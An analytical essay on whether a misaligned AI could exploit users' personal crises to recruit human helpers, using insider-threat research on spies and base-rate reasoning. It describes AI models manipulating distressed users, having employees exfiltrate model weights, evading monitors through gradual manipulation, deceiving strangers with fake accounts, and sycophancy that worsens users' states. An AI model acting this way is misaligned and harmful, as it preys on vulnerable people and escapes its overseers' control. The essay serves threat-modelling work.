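# Could a misaligned AI exploit users' personal crises to gain human helpers?

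## Personal crises and the betrayal of trust

Studies of spies, saboteurs and thieves inside organisations have often found that something had gone badly wrong in the person's life shortly before the act, such as a marriage ending, debts piling up, a parent's death or an impending dismissal. Very many people now talk to AI systems about troubles like these, which has led to the worry that an AI system with aims of its own might find people in crisis and get them to do something harmful on its behalf. How seriously to take this worry depends partly on how crises lead to betrayal, which researchers were studying long before chatbots existed.

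A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues a goal contrary to what its developers or users intend. A helper is a person who does something that serves a misaligned AI's goal, whether or not they know whom they serve. An insider is a person whom an organisation has trusted with access to something valuable and who could misuse that access. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) points out that US government definitions of insider risk cover harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". These definitions therefore include an employee who is careless or who misunderstands whom she is working for. The paper also treats AI models as insiders, since organisations now give them authorised access too. The worry about personal crises instead concerns a human insider whose help an AI seeks.

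A volunteer offers to help a foreign power or other outsider unprompted, while a recruit helps because someone approached and persuaded them. *Why Spy Now?*, by the CIA psychologist Ursula Wilder (2017), describes both. Jim Nicholson, a CIA officer, volunteered to spy for Russia after seeing how well his colleague Aldrich Ames had done by spying for it. Sharon Scranage, a CIA secretary posted to Africa, was recruited. Two days after she arrived, an American colleague introduced her to the man who became her handler. He drew her into an affair, then frightened her into giving him more and more. Some cases fall in between. Jeffrey Carney, a US Air Force linguist in West Berlin, crossed Checkpoint Charlie one night in 1983 to defect, but East German officers persuaded him to return to his base as a spy. The difference matters for AI because a system that only responds to volunteers has far less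 to do than one that must recruit.

An AI might want human helpers for tasks it can't do through software alone, such as carrying a parcel, plugging in a cable or handling a laboratory sample. Passwords, badges and the authority to approve a payment belong to particular people. Signing a lease or opening a bank account takes legal standing, which an AI system lacks. Some valuable computer networks have no connection to the internet, so an AI would need someone at the keyboard to get in. AI companies are an obvious place to look for helpers, since their staff have access to the models themselves. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) discusses employees and contractors who might steal, misuse or alter an unreleased model, and notes that even leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders. It lists human motives such as grievance, ideology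 and work for a foreign state. Persuasion by an AI has had less attention. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compared a trial safety analysis for a company called RobotCorp with British guidance on insider risk. One surprising finding was that the analysis had left out any malign influence of the AI over employees.

### The critical path

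Shaw and Sellers's *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, a 2015 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, gives a widely used account of how trusted employees come to betray their organizations. They borrowed the idea of a critical path from business and medicine, where people use it to find where a process is most likely to fail. They studied cases of insiders who had spied, leaked, committed sabotage or attacked colleagues. For each case, they asked what vulnerabilities the person had brought to the job, what had provoked them, what colleagues could have noticed, and why managers had failed to stop them or had made matters worse.

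The path starts with predispositions. Shaw and Sellers list medical or psychiatric conditions that affect judgment (notably alcoholism), personality problems, a history of breaking rules, risky acquaintances and unusual travel. John Walker, who later ran a Soviet spy ring in the US Navy, was arrested for burgling a petrol station in 1955, and a judge let him choose between jail and enlistment. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, said that police corruption in his family "really lowered the bar" for him. Shaw and Sellers write that "Normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts." It is hard to see what could disprove this, since a hostile act is itself a sign of poor adjustment. But they also say that only a small minority of people with these characteristics go on to do harm, and only after further stress.

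Stressors are personal, professional or financial events that put pressure on a person. Even a promotion can be a stressor, because it can take effort to adjust to. Everyone experiences stressors, but the claim is that they most strongly affect people who already have the predispositions. General Strain Theory, a theory in criminology, explains juvenile crime in a similar way. Ames and Nicholson both began spying partly because of financial stress.

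Under that pressure, people start to show concerning behaviours that others at work can see, such as quarrels, lateness, security breaches and unreported foreign travel. A trait classed as a predisposition before someone takes the job counts as a concerning behaviour once it shows at work. Jonathan Pollard, who spied on the US Navy for Israel, had threatened to sue his supervisor and told dramatic lies about kidnapping and torture.

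The employer's response partly determines what happens next. Managers may ignore the problem, or privacy rules and boundaries between offices may keep them from learning about it. They may also respond so harshly that they provoke the attack. One company dismissed its chief information officer for monitoring executives' communications. Several years later he hacked the company, and said he did it because security staff had treated him rudely and angrily. The US Army ignored psychological advice against deploying Chelsea Manning, who gave WikiLeaks a huge store of secret files in 2010. After a violent episode and a demotion, the Army took away her weapon but not her access to secret files.

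The hostile act usually takes preparation, such as researching, rehearsing, testing access and sometimes asking for help from people who may not know what they are helping with.

Shaw and Sellers argue that the risk of a hostile act rises as these factors accumulate, and that they tend to appear in roughly the order given. Very few employees in any organisation show all of them. Even someone who does may not commit a hostile act if other circumstances restrain them or the employer intervenes well. Shaw and Sellers wrote mainly for security staff, but they mention that recruiters could use the same framework.

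The evidence for the ordering is thin. It rests on an unpublished 2010 manuscript, a preliminary analysis of a database of insider cases, and the same article later presents the order of events as an example of a hypothesis for researchers to test. The claim about interventions has even less support. It is plausible, and managers who have helped an employee through a bad year would probably agree with it, but case files record only the betrayals that happened, not those that an intervention prevented.

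### Thomas Dolce

Shaw and Sellers illustrate a personal stressor by quoting Thomas Dolce, a civilian analyst for the US Army who passed secrets to South Africa. "I was a real mess for about three years," he told an interviewer after his conviction. His mother had died suddenly. About a year later, doctors found that his wife had cancer, and she died after about three years of illness. He said he did most of his spying in those three years.

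In *Md. Man Pleads Guilty To Spying for S. Africa*, a Washington Post report, Valentine (1988) writes that Dolce, a mathematician at a weapons evaluation centre in Maryland, admitted delivering batches of classified documents on 40 or more occasions between the autumn of 1979 and the summer of 1983. Prosecutors found no sign that he took money. He had moved to South Africa in 1971 and come back disappointed with the jobs on offer. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Army Weapons Analyst Admits Spying for S. Africa* adds that he had sold his American home to go. Later, while working for the Army, he wrote an unclassified paper on clandestine warfare and sent it round the State Department and the CIA, but nobody responded. He then posted it to the South African embassy. An attaché met him and said that his country would be "most appreciative" of anything more, and the deliveries followed.

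Parts of the critical path are easy to identify in this case. Emigrating to a foreign country and remaining attached to it counts as a predisposition. The two deaths and the illness are severe stressors, and his own government's indifference to his paper may have been a smaller one. The middle of the path is harder to identify, because neither newspaper reports any trouble at work or mishandling by his employer, unless the silence that met his paper counts.

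The crisis also didn't give Dolce his motive. He had wanted to help South Africa for years, and he told the FBI he was doing what the United States should have been doing. Grief may have weakened whatever had held him back. The dates are consistent with that reading but don't prove it. About four years passed between his mother's death and his wife's, and he spied for about four years. But he said only that most of the activity took place during his wife's illness, so the first deliveries may have come earlier. He also had good reason to want sympathy when he gave this account. Finally, Dolce volunteered. Nobody sought him out because his wife was sick, and the attaché welcomed him warmly only after he had made the first approach.

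### Personality, crisis and opportunity

Wilder argues that espionage requires a personality dysfunction, a state of crisis, and ease of opportunity. She made this argument in a classified 2003 essay, based partly on interviews with imprisoned spies, and maintained it in 2017. Her account covers only spies who act mainly for themselves and excludes those who act from conscience.

She writes that psychologists consistently find psychopathy, narcissism, immaturity and grandiosity in spies, with little empathy or foresight to balance them. Many people have some of these traits and never do anything wrong.

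Wilder defines a personal crisis as a state so serious and urgent that the person feels under immediate threat, loses perspective and fixates on finding a way out. Others can often see the cause, such as looming bankruptcy, divorce or dismissal, but some crises are invisible. Nicholson held a senior grade and lived a solid middle-class life, but privately felt humiliated that he had no savings and could not give his children more. A person in crisis can develop what Wilder calls "tunnel vision", in which they focus on the present trouble, lose their sense of lasting consequences and may see a crime as a solution. The invisible cases make her theory harder to test, because if a private feeling of failure is enough, an investigator who talks to a convicted spy for long enough will nearly always find a crisis.

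Opportunity means access to secrets together with a customer who seems safe and rewarding. In her view, the internet has changed this element most, because a prospective spy or leaker no longer has to walk into an embassy.

Personality, crisis and opportunity reinforce one another. People with difficult personalities lose more jobs, have more family trouble and run into more debt, so they have more crises than most. A crisis then strains their weak ability to cope and brings out their worst traits just when they need to be steady. They are quick to take any escape offered, and a recruiter who notices may deliberately make the crisis worse. Carney's night in Berlin shows how fast this can happen. He felt wronged by his family and by the supervisors who had stripped him of his certificate to teach languages. Every acquaintance he asked out that evening turned him down. He drank alone, thought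 about suicide, and happened to read about a Taiwanese pilot whom mainland China had celebrated as a hero for defecting. Carney was close enough to defect by taxi.

Wilder thinks the internet can worsen each part of this by feeding compulsions such as gambling, supplying excuses, and putting isolated people in touch with strangers who egg them on. She acknowledges in a footnote that some people online instead ease a troubled person's loneliness and point them towards lawful ways out.

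The critical path gives the employer a large role and has no separate place for the customer. Wilder includes the customer in one of her three conditions and discusses the employer mainly under remedies. An AI seeking human helpers would be in the customer's position, so her account is more useful for thinking about that case. In both accounts, a crisis acts on someone who was already vulnerable and does not make a traitor by itself. Wilder writes, "While life crises are ubiquitous, criminal responses remain rare."

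### How the critical path has fared

Shaw and Sellers intended the critical path for assessing employees who had already come to the attention of security staff. They did not claim to be able to predict who would do harm, and wrote that the science of determining security risks "remains in its infancy" and that its ability to make such predictions is "not well established".

The model's developers, who earn money by training people to use it, have since said that it still needs full validation against known offenders and suitable comparison groups. In a pilot, people in good standing averaged 14.8 points on their risk scale, people referred for investigation 27.0, and known offenders 51.7. These gaps are wide and in the expected direction, but a known offender's file is bound to record more trouble than the file of someone who was never investigated. The scale mostly adds factors together,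 which the developers acknowledge is an assumption. They also do not know how quickly a stressor's effect fades, or whether the effect of some stressors, such as the death of a child, ever does.

In the CREST Security Review (2024), Shaw reported several additions to the framework, many of them prompted by practitioners who had taken the training. Stressors now include mergers, changes of leadership and community-wide events such as the pandemic. He suggests that suicidal thoughts may lead to insider acts in some of the many people who have them and do not take their lives, and he warns security managers against assuming that an employee in therapy is safe. He calls such ideas hypotheses and the whole framework "a useful heuristic". Adding stressors makes the list more complete, but it also makes it easier to find one in anyone's life.

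Independent evidence suggests that predispositions matter somewhat but are of little use for identifying who poses a risk. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which applies personnel security to AI systems, describes the risk associated with narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) as only "slightly higher". In *Psychological assessments predict insider threat risk-mitigation measures, but only marginally*, Lilja-Lolax, Alm and Annell (2026) studied 650 people who had applied for Swedish military training and later faced a security investigation that ended in a formal decision. They compared these people's original selection results with those of people who had not faced such an investigation. Ratings of general psychological functioning did not distinguish the groups. Ratings of suitability for command did so weakly, and the difference mostly disappeared after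 the researchers controlled for age, sex and intelligence. In 361 of the cases, the trouble first arose after selection, on average about four years later. Most of it was ordinary crime, especially drugs and violence, so the study provides little evidence about spies. But it fits the view that what happens to people after they join matters at least as much as what an interviewer could have seen beforehand. PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's research centre for personnel security, had already advised in 2019 that any wider psychological screening should cover only the groups at highest risk.

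The most direct recent test of stressors had mixed results. Forsyth, Ewens and Anglim (2026), in *Personality and situational predictors of insider threat*, asked 470 people, most of them in Australia, to imagine themselves in a workplace and rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to commit fraud, sabotage a computer system or spy. They rated each act with no added circumstances, and again while imagining that they faced dismissal, felt betrayed by the organisation or could make a large sum of money. The threat of dismissal raised the average rating for fraud from 1.70 to 2.13 and for sabotage from 1.26 to 1.61, but lowered it for espionage from 1.89 to 1.64.

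Dark personality traits predicted the answers strongly, and about as well without the threat of dismissal as with it (correlations of 0.52 and 0.51). Pressure and personality both mattered, but the study does not show that pressure works mainly on vulnerable people, which is the central claim of both models. Answering a question about an imagined dismissal is also very different from losing a job. Still, the split between fraud and espionage is a reason to doubt that one path leads to every kind of betrayal. *The prince of insiders* argues that even intellectual property theft has several pathways.

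*SoK*, a 2025 systematic review by Saddiqa and Ruohonen, found that psychological research on insider threats is underdeveloped and has little theory. Forsyth and colleagues note that an earlier review by the same pair found no relevant papers in psychology journals.

Another problem is that nearly all of these cases, Wilder's included, concern people who got caught. She warns that hindsight makes the signs look more obvious than they were at the time. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside the US Defense Intelligence Agency, has been used as an example of opposite kinds of behaviour. Shaw and Sellers cited her as a case of concerning behaviour because she reportedly walked out of an urgent Pentagon meeting and alienated colleagues. The model's developers have since cited her as a spy who kept quiet and escaped notice. Somebody who is going through a divorce, drinking and late for work is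 probably easier to catch than somebody calm. If so, crises are less common among spies in general than among the spies we know about, though nobody can say by how much.

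## The argument for AI recruitment through crisis, and the case against it

A human recruiter first has to find out that somebody is in trouble. Wilder writes that intelligence officers learn to spot the outward signs, such as stormy relationships or frequent changes of job, and then work out what lies beneath them. People who confide in an AI system save it most of this work. The argument that a misaligned AI could recruit helpers through their personal crises has five premises:

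1. People tell AI systems about their crises early and in private.
2. A system with very many users can compare them and pick out the most promising.
3. It can wait for the moment when a person is most likely to agree.
4. It can offer sympathy, a justification for the act and a way out of the trouble.
5. It can try many times and needs only a few successes.

If all of these are true, a misaligned AI with enough users could give some who are already under strain a final push, meaning encouragement that turns them toward a specific harmful act. The argument also assumes that the AI has a goal that human helpers would serve, and that it would try to recruit them.

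### Where the worry comes from

Much of the writing about AI and recruitment concerns foreign governments. ChinaTalk's essay *The US-China AI Companion Race* gives the fullest version of the argument. It discusses AI companions, which are chatbots that offer friendship, romance or emotional support, and predicts that a hostile state with access to another country's companions could learn who works on secret programmes and who is bitter about a missed promotion, then approach each person at the time and in the words most likely to work. Scientific American's *Chatbot Honeypot*, an opinion article from 2023, had already described companion apps as a possible trap for people with access to secrets. It mainly warned that users might give secrets away unintentionally, and it reported no sign that the most popular apps were exploiting anyone. In SpyCast's *AI Companions May Be China's Next Recruitment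 Tool* (2026), Chip Usher, who spent 32 years in the CIA, predicts that recruiters will use the data from these apps as a roadmap.

John Berry, a lawyer who has represented security clearance holders for 27 years, suggests in ClearanceJobs' *The Security Clearance Risks of AI Companions and Chatbots* (2026) that a foreign power could use someone's romance with an AI companion to coerce them. He thinks the risk lies in how a person uses a companion, and says questions about AI use already come up in his clients' clearance cases. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, notes in *China Is Treating AI Companions as a National Security Risk* (2026) that new Chinese rules, whose stated aims include national security, require companies to curb emotional dependency. The institute wants American agencies to find out whether foreign powers could exploit companion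 apps.

Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* that a misaligned system working inside an AI company would have good reason to manipulate the company's employees, for example to get more access or to have someone copy the model to an outside server. They discuss blackmail, bribery, deception and honest-seeming persuasion. They also say the system could use personal information from routine conversations to manipulate people better, but they don't give crises a special role.

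The argument about crises therefore combines a method described by writers on companions with a motive described by researchers on misalignment. The method is less effective for a misaligned AI than for a state. A state that runs its own companion app controls the records, has money to spend and can send an officer to meet the recruit. A misaligned AI would usually have to work through a product owned by someone else, who would want to stop it.

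### The case for

People tell chatbots things they keep from everyone else. Scientific American quotes a user of the companion app Replika who had talked to it about things "that no one else on this planet knows about". The article adds that people with security clearances may find companions especially attractive, because their employers discourage them from discussing their work or its toll with anyone in their private lives. Some crises, like Jim Nicholson's, are invisible to colleagues, and a person in such a crisis may tell only a chatbot how they feel. FDD points out that companion apps remember personal details and influence their users over months or years. Such an app could follow the breakdown of a user's marriage from the first quarrels.

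To recruit someone through a crisis, an AI must know about the crisis and also know that the person has access to something worth having. That access may come up without any prying. *Chatbot Honeypot* describes a companion called Jed, which asked what the writer did for a living on the same morning the writer created it.

Shaw and Sellers come close to describing how a recruiter might compare candidates. They suggest giving people points for each kind of risk factor on their critical path to a hostile act. Security staff could use the total to decide whom to investigate first, and intelligence officers could use it to judge whether a prospective agent is open to recruitment or too great a risk. Regular updates would show how the person's situation was changing. Shaw and Sellers cite no case of anyone using this method. They also do not say at what score a person becomes too unreliable to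 recruit, which makes the total hard to interpret because the same troubles raise both openness and risk.

An AI system that talks with people every day would have much of the information needed for such a score, though it would hear only the user's side of any quarrel with an employer. It would also have far more candidates than a human recruiter. ChinaTalk estimates that a Cold War case officer, the intelligence officer who recruits and runs agents, could handle perhaps five agents. A chatbot usually deals with each person's conversations separately, so it can't compare users directly, but the argument doesn't require it to. If every copy of a model applied the same standard to the person it was talking to, the copies would together approach the most promising people, even if none of them knew about the others.

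Timing matters because the state that makes a person recruitable may not last. Jeffrey Carney decided to defect during one night of drinking alone, and a stranger would have needed great luck to meet him that night. Edward Lee Howard's crisis lasted longer. After the CIA dismissed him in 1983 over signs of petty theft and drug use, he drank more heavily and grew angrier for months, and he eventually defected to Russia. Even established sources can be hard to reach. ChinaTalk gives the example of a prized CIA source in Russian military research who often felt alone and unappreciated, and whom the agency could contact only once every few months. A person in crisis could talk to a chatbot the same night.

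Wilder writes that intelligence services have long exploited personal crises to recruit agents, and that unscrupulous services create them. Such a service may drive up a target's gambling debts or draw him into a risky affair with a partner it controls. It may also cause similar trouble for a relative, then offer the target espionage as the way to rescue her. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American nonprofit, warns in *The Digital Case Officer* (2025) that an AI recruiter without explicit guardrails could exploit personal tragedy in ways that a human officer would reject. Wilder's account suggests that many human officers would not reject them. Still, the services she describes have lovers, creditors and cash to use, and she does not say how often the method works.

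The recruiter's offer also matters. Wilder says that good handlers, the officers who manage spies, present themselves as willing to reward the spy and able to keep him safe. The relationship often becomes intense, at least for the spy. "I hate silence," Robert Hanssen wrote to his Russian handlers when they had not replied. The East Germans who sent Carney back to his base told him he could be "a soldier on the Invisible Front", working for peace, and would earn the right to return. Some spies find their own excuses, as Hanssen did when he told an interviewer that "a little espionage" counted for almost nothing beside everything else in history.

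A chatbot can offer sympathy and excuses at any hour, but it would have much more difficulty providing a way out of the crisis. Someone on the edge of bankruptcy needs money, which the AI would have to possess and deliver. Nobody can offer a way out to someone whose wife is dying, although a cause or a distraction might feel like one.

Levy, Yang and Pelrine surveyed eight researchers for *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026). On average, the researchers estimated that persuasion by a misaligned AI would raise the chance of a person making a dangerous decision by about 20 to 30 percentage points. They disagreed about whether emotional bonding, the form of persuasion closest to recruitment through crisis, would work.

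Mulligan (2026), a former CIA case officer, thinks AI can already help with persuasion. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, he recommends that officers consult a language model before meeting an agent, to learn what to say, what to avoid and which objections to expect. He also sees that tailored messages could undermine their own effect. As they become more common and more effective, people can no longer tell whether a message convinces them because it is true or because it is well targeted, so they have reason to put less trust in anything that does not reach them in person. This caution is sensible, but a person in crisis may be the least likely to exercise it.

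The rest of the argument concerns how many people an AI could try to recruit. According to Mulligan, a case officer caught in the act can expect expulsion at best, and the recruited agent can expect prison. These risks make human recruiters selective. Dassanayake and colleagues point out that an AI system can keep manipulating many different employees for long periods without fatigue or hesitation. *When AI Agents Recruit*, an article about extremist recruitment, adds that newer AI agents can plan, use digital tools, keep track of context and coordinate other AI agents through several stages of a task.

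Suppose, for illustration, that one attempt in 10,000 succeeded. An AI that made 100,000 attempts would gain ten helpers. One might be enough if that person could copy an AI company's unreleased model. But the other 99,990 people would have refused, missed the hint or told somebody about the attempt.

### The case against

Almost everyone gets through a crisis without betraying anybody, so an AI that learns of a user's divorce still knows very little about whether he would help it. A supporter of the argument can fairly reply that the AI doesn't need to predict who will say yes, since it can simply try. But the argument then depends almost entirely on the AI making many attempts, and much less on it choosing the person and moment carefully.

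People in crisis may also make poor helpers. If calm spies are better at escaping notice, an AI that looked for people in crisis would be choosing helpers who are more likely to get caught.

Most chatbot users also have no access to a weapons laboratory or an unreleased AI model, and a crisis can take access away from those who do. Dismissal, for example, is a severe stressor, but the employer normally takes back the badge. A dismissed employee can still do some kinds of damage. Shaw and Sellers cite a study in which dismissed employees, who had grudges and knew the systems, carried out more than 80 percent of the sabotage of information systems in critical infrastructure. But stealing something the employer keeps behind a locked door is harder for someone who no longer works there.

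Intelligence services have a similar problem with walk-ins, the volunteers who turn up unannounced. Mulligan writes that most of them are deranged, lying, planted by the other side or otherwise unhelpful. Services see them anyway, because many of their most valuable agents began as walk-ins and nobody can tell on arrival which ones will be useful. An AI looking for helpers among distressed users would face the same uncertainty, usually with only their messages to judge by. Some would exaggerate their access, and others would promise to act and then do nothing.

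Someone in crisis may have excellent access but be too unstable to use it. Wilder says that once the spying has begun, handlers work hard to stabilise their agents and step in to prevent or resolve crises in their lives, because an unstable agent can't attend to security or keep up a cover. She notes the irony that crises made these people ready to spy in the first place. An AI would have to exploit a person's distress and then relieve it. This is a strong argument against any plan that requires a helper to keep a secret for years. It matters much less for a single act, such as plugging in a device, which someone could do in one night while still in crisis.

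Supporters can also cite ChinaTalk's prediction that most people with power and secrets will come to depend on AI, both professionally and emotionally, within ten years. If that happens, the pool of users an AI could target will include many people worth recruiting, though they will still be a tiny share of it.

Every approach to a user also leaves records or witnesses, such as a chat log, an automatic flag or a friend whom the user told. A human recruiter can make an offer in person with nothing written down, but a chatbot makes its offer in writing, usually on the computers of a company that has an interest in finding it, and the user can save a copy. People also sometimes let their plans slip. Shaw and Sellers cite a study of insider attacks on financial firms in which other people, mostly colleagues, had specific information about the plans in 31 percent of cases.

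Traces are a particular problem for an AI that relies on making many attempts. If one user reported an approach, the developer could search the model's other conversations for the same pattern. That search might lead investigators to everyone the model had ever approached, whereas a human spy who botches a recruitment endangers himself and perhaps a few agents. The developer could then withdraw or retrain the model.

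Dassanayake and colleagues reply that manipulation can be indistinguishable from helpful assistance and can build up gradually over many interactions, so a monitor that looks for single odd events may miss it. This is convincing about the early stages, because sympathy for a user whose wife has left him is what the company hopes its chatbot will show. It is less convincing about the later stage, when the AI has to steer the person to a particular act. Most people who read a chatbot advising a grieving engineer to copy secret files would see that something was wrong. The AI could disguise the request, but then it would be relying on deception, and it is unclear why it would need the engineer's grief.

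One objection is that an AI has easier ways to get help, such as paying for it. Mulligan notes in a footnote that an AI surveillance system could advertise small jobs, such as examining a piece of rubbish or taking a photograph, and people nearby would do them for a small fee. These people would not need to be in crisis or know who the work was for.

Payment works on insiders too. Lisenbee's *Covert Connections* describes how foreign adversaries, particularly China, use fake LinkedIn profiles and lucrative job offers to get secrets from current and former US Defense Department employees. Lisenbee calls the tactic low-risk and low-cost. The Washington Times (2025) reported an official American warning about recruiters who pose as consulting firms, headhunters and think tanks. Intelligence services know how to exploit personal crises, yet they still put considerable effort into fake consulting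 offers. This is some evidence that recruiting with money is easier, but it isn't conclusive, because no intelligence service has had millions of people regularly confiding in it, as an AI could.

Deception also takes little effort. Levy and colleagues describe a case from July 2026 in which an AI model, during a security test, used fake accounts to press a stranger to accept malicious code, without exploiting any crisis in the stranger's life. Deceiving people is safer for the AI than recruiting them as knowing helpers, because deceived people have no guilty secret to confess and may never realise that anything happened.

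Payment and deception both have limits. The AI must get money before it can pay anyone, and payments leave records. Deception works best when the task looks innocent. People can easily believe that a parcel is harmless, but an engineer who copies a company's most closely guarded model knows that this is serious and would want a strong reason to do it.

An AI could also offer payment to people in crisis. Dassanayake and colleagues think that a small fraction of ambitious staff might compromise security for an extreme personal gain. An employee about to lose his house might do it for much less, and an AI that knew about his situation would know to ask him. So the objection weakens the idea that an AI would usually get help through long, sympathetic conversations more than it weakens the idea that knowing people's troubles would be valuable to a recruiter.

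### Harm without a plan

A chatbot could also push someone in crisis toward a harmful act without having any goal of its own. Chatbots tend to agree with their users and adapt to them as a conversation goes on. If a man is furious with his employer, for example, a chatbot may agree that he has suffered an injustice, and agree again when he comes back angrier the next night. After some weeks, he may be sure of things he only suspected at the start, without having talked to a friend who might have told him to calm down.

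The best-known form of this worry concerns "AI-induced psychosis", a name for delusions that conversations with a chatbot may cause or make worse. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a Reddit discussion from April 2025 that began with a user whose partner had come to believe they had "the answers to the universe". The discussion drew more than 1,500 replies, many with similar stories about friends and relatives. The supplement says that the problem has persisted despite AI companies' efforts. If so, companies can fail to remove behaviour they don't want, which should worry anyone who relies on them to catch a misaligned AI. But this doesn't show that the chatbots were pursuing a goal.

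*Manipulating minds*, a RAND report by Treyger, Matveyenko and Ayer, examines whether AI-induced psychosis could become a threat to national security. According to HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis Raises New Questions for National Security*, they found limited evidence and noted that most documented cases involve people with earlier mental health conditions. They expect the most likely near-term harms to be small in scale and not to affect people in critical roles. They are more concerned about adversaries who deliberately target particular people, and about more advanced AI systems. Their position takes the present danger to distressed users seriously while leaving open the possibility of recruitment later.

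An agreeable chatbot and a recruiting AI would produce different patterns of harm. The agreeable chatbot would encourage whoever happened to be talking to it, mostly people with no special access. These users would usually have thought of the act themselves, and their acts would have no common purpose. A recruiting AI would concentrate on people with useful access and steer them toward acts that served its goal. Reports of chatbots encouraging distressed users to do harmful things, including cases that have led to lawsuits, therefore fit both explanations unless they also show whom the chatbot singled out and who first raised the idea. Even singling people out would not prove that a chatbot had a plan, since one experiment that trained models on users' approval produced models that manipulated only the more vulnerable users.

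### Where the two sides part

Somebody could accept everything that Wilder and Shaw and Sellers say about human spies and still take either side. The disagreement comes down to five points:

- **How rarely people in crisis betray a trust.** Sceptics think it is so rare that knowing about a crisis hardly helps. Supporters need only a rate that yields a few helpers among millions of users.
- **What AI systems know and would do.** A system may hear about a divorce without knowing where the user works, and it may know both without having any goal that would make it act on them.
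- **Whether a chatbot's urging moves people to act.** Changing someone's opinion is much easier than getting them to commit a crime, and sceptics doubt that distress closes the gap.
- **Whether the people reached would be useful.** This depends heavily on the task, because a single errand asks far less of a helper than years of spying, and a paid stranger might do the errand just as well.
- **Whether the conversations would give the attempt away.** For the argument to work, helpers have to act before a monitor, a colleague or one of the many people who refused raises the alarm.

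## How rarely people in crisis betray a trust

For an AI looking for helpers, the base rate that matters most is the share of people in crisis who betray a trust. Researchers have mostly counted how many of the people who betrayed a trust had been in crisis. The two figures are easy to confuse, and they can differ by a factor of many thousands.

### Crises in the lives of known spies

Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or closely related offences, such as leaking secrets or acting as an unregistered foreign agent. Of these, 68 began between 1947 and 1979, 74 in the 1980s, and 67 between 1990 and 2015. The cases come from a database that PERSEREC built over 30 years, mostly from newspapers, biographies and other published sources. It includes people convicted in court, as well as some who defected, died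 before trial or pleaded guilty to a lesser charge. Herbig's figures end in 2015, and PERSEREC closed in October 2024, according to the *Personnel Security* web page of OPA, the Defense Department office that ran it.

In an appendix, Herbig counts the personal troubles that these sources reported in the six months before the espionage began. These are the main ones:

| Reported before the espionage began | People | Share of the 209 |
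|---|---|---|
| Trouble with debt | 68 | 33% |
| Greed, or a strong wish for money | 36 | 17% |
| Financial irresponsibility | 22 | 11% |
| Marital problems | 20 | 10% |
| Start of an extramarital affair | 20 | 10% |
| Separation or divorce | 19 | 9% |
| New engagement or marriage | 11 | 5% |
| Death of a relative or close friend | 7 | 3% |
| Diagnosis of a terminal illness | 5 | 2% |

She also looked for triggers, events that seem to have led a person who was already struggling to act. Her example, from an article by T. J. Thompson, is someone going through a divorce who copes until one more lawyer's bill arrives. She found 16 immediate financial crises, 16 conflicts at work or elsewhere, five separations or divorces, and two threats to the person or their family. One person can have several entries, so at most 39 of the 209, or 19 percent, had a recorded trigger.

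These shares look low beside Wilder's claim that a state of crisis is essential to espionage. But Herbig warns that much of the information is missing, and her percentages are of all 209 people, so someone whose file doesn't mention a crisis is counted as not having had one. Debts leave records with banks and courts, while a private grief may leave none, which could be part of why money is so prominent. Several entries also depend on what colleagues or friends noticed and were willing to report. Hindsight, however, raises the figures, and so does defining a crisis loosely enough to include a new engagement.

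Shaw and Sellers cite much higher figures. In a 2010 study, 78 percent of insiders had at least one negative experience at work before they contacted a foreign government, and 92 percent had one before they handed over controlled or classified information. Poor performance reviews, stressful working environments and trouble with other people all counted. The study is the same unpublished manuscript that the ordering of the critical path is based on, and Shaw and Sellers don't give the number of cases or how far back the author looked. The percentage would probably rise somewhat between the two points anyway, because spies normally make contact before handing anything over, which leaves more time for something to go wrong at work.

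The 92 percent figure and Herbig's 8 percent for conflicts could both be right, because having had a bad review at some point is a far easier condition to meet than having had a quarrel that seems to have set off the espionage. A researcher can get almost any figure by choosing how bad the event must be and how recently it must have happened.

### The missing comparison group

None of these figures can show how dangerous a crisis is, because they all start from people who offended. To find out, a researcher would also need to know how often the same troubles came to similar people who did not offend. The relationship follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for reversing a probability of this kind:

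*rate of offending among people in crisis ÷ average rate of offending = share of offenders who were in crisis ÷ share of everyone who is in crisis*

Debt, for example, troubled 33 percent of Herbig's offenders. If a third of all people in comparable jobs also had trouble with debt, knowing about someone's debts would not help identify a spy. If only one in ten did, people with debt trouble would offend at about 3.3 times the average rate.

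The same formula limits how informative a common stressor can be. Suppose that half of all employees have a bad review or a quarrel with a colleague over the period in question. Even if every spy were among them, those employees would offend at only twice the average rate. If 78 percent of spies were among them, they would offend at about 1.6 times the average rate.

Rarer events could be more informative. If, for illustration, 1 percent of comparable adults separated or divorced in any six months, Herbig's 9 percent would mean that people going through a separation offended at about nine times the average rate. Nearly all of them would still be innocent. Some of the difference might come from difficult personalities that lead to both failed marriages and rule-breaking. That would matter to an AI that planned to exploit the distress itself, but not to one that was only choosing whom to approach.

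Herbig makes one loose comparison with the general public. Among spies whose marital status she knew, the share who were separated or divorced when they began spying rose from 6 percent in the earliest group to 15 percent in the latest. She attributes this to the rise in divorce among Americans, so the increase is not evidence that divorce has become a more common route into spying.

Some research on insiders has comparison groups but doesn't measure crises separately. The Swedish study of military applicants did not count crises, and the pilot by the critical path's developers used a total score that mixes stressors with everything else. The developers would like to see a study that compares people with no history of insider acts, people whom investigators suspected and then cleared, and people who faced charges. If such a study recorded crises separately, with the same effort for each group,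 it would supply most of the formula's inputs.

There may never be enough known spies to estimate reliably how often people in crisis become spies. Wilder counts 20 arrests of American insiders for espionage in 1984 and 1985 together, a record period, and concludes that the numbers are too small to predict who in an organisation will become a spy. *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening to Prevent Insider Attacks* (Baweja, McGrath and colleagues, 2019) suggests studying ordinary misconduct at work, which is much more common than insider attacks. But a crisis might well make someone late, careless or rude without making them any more likely to commit treason.

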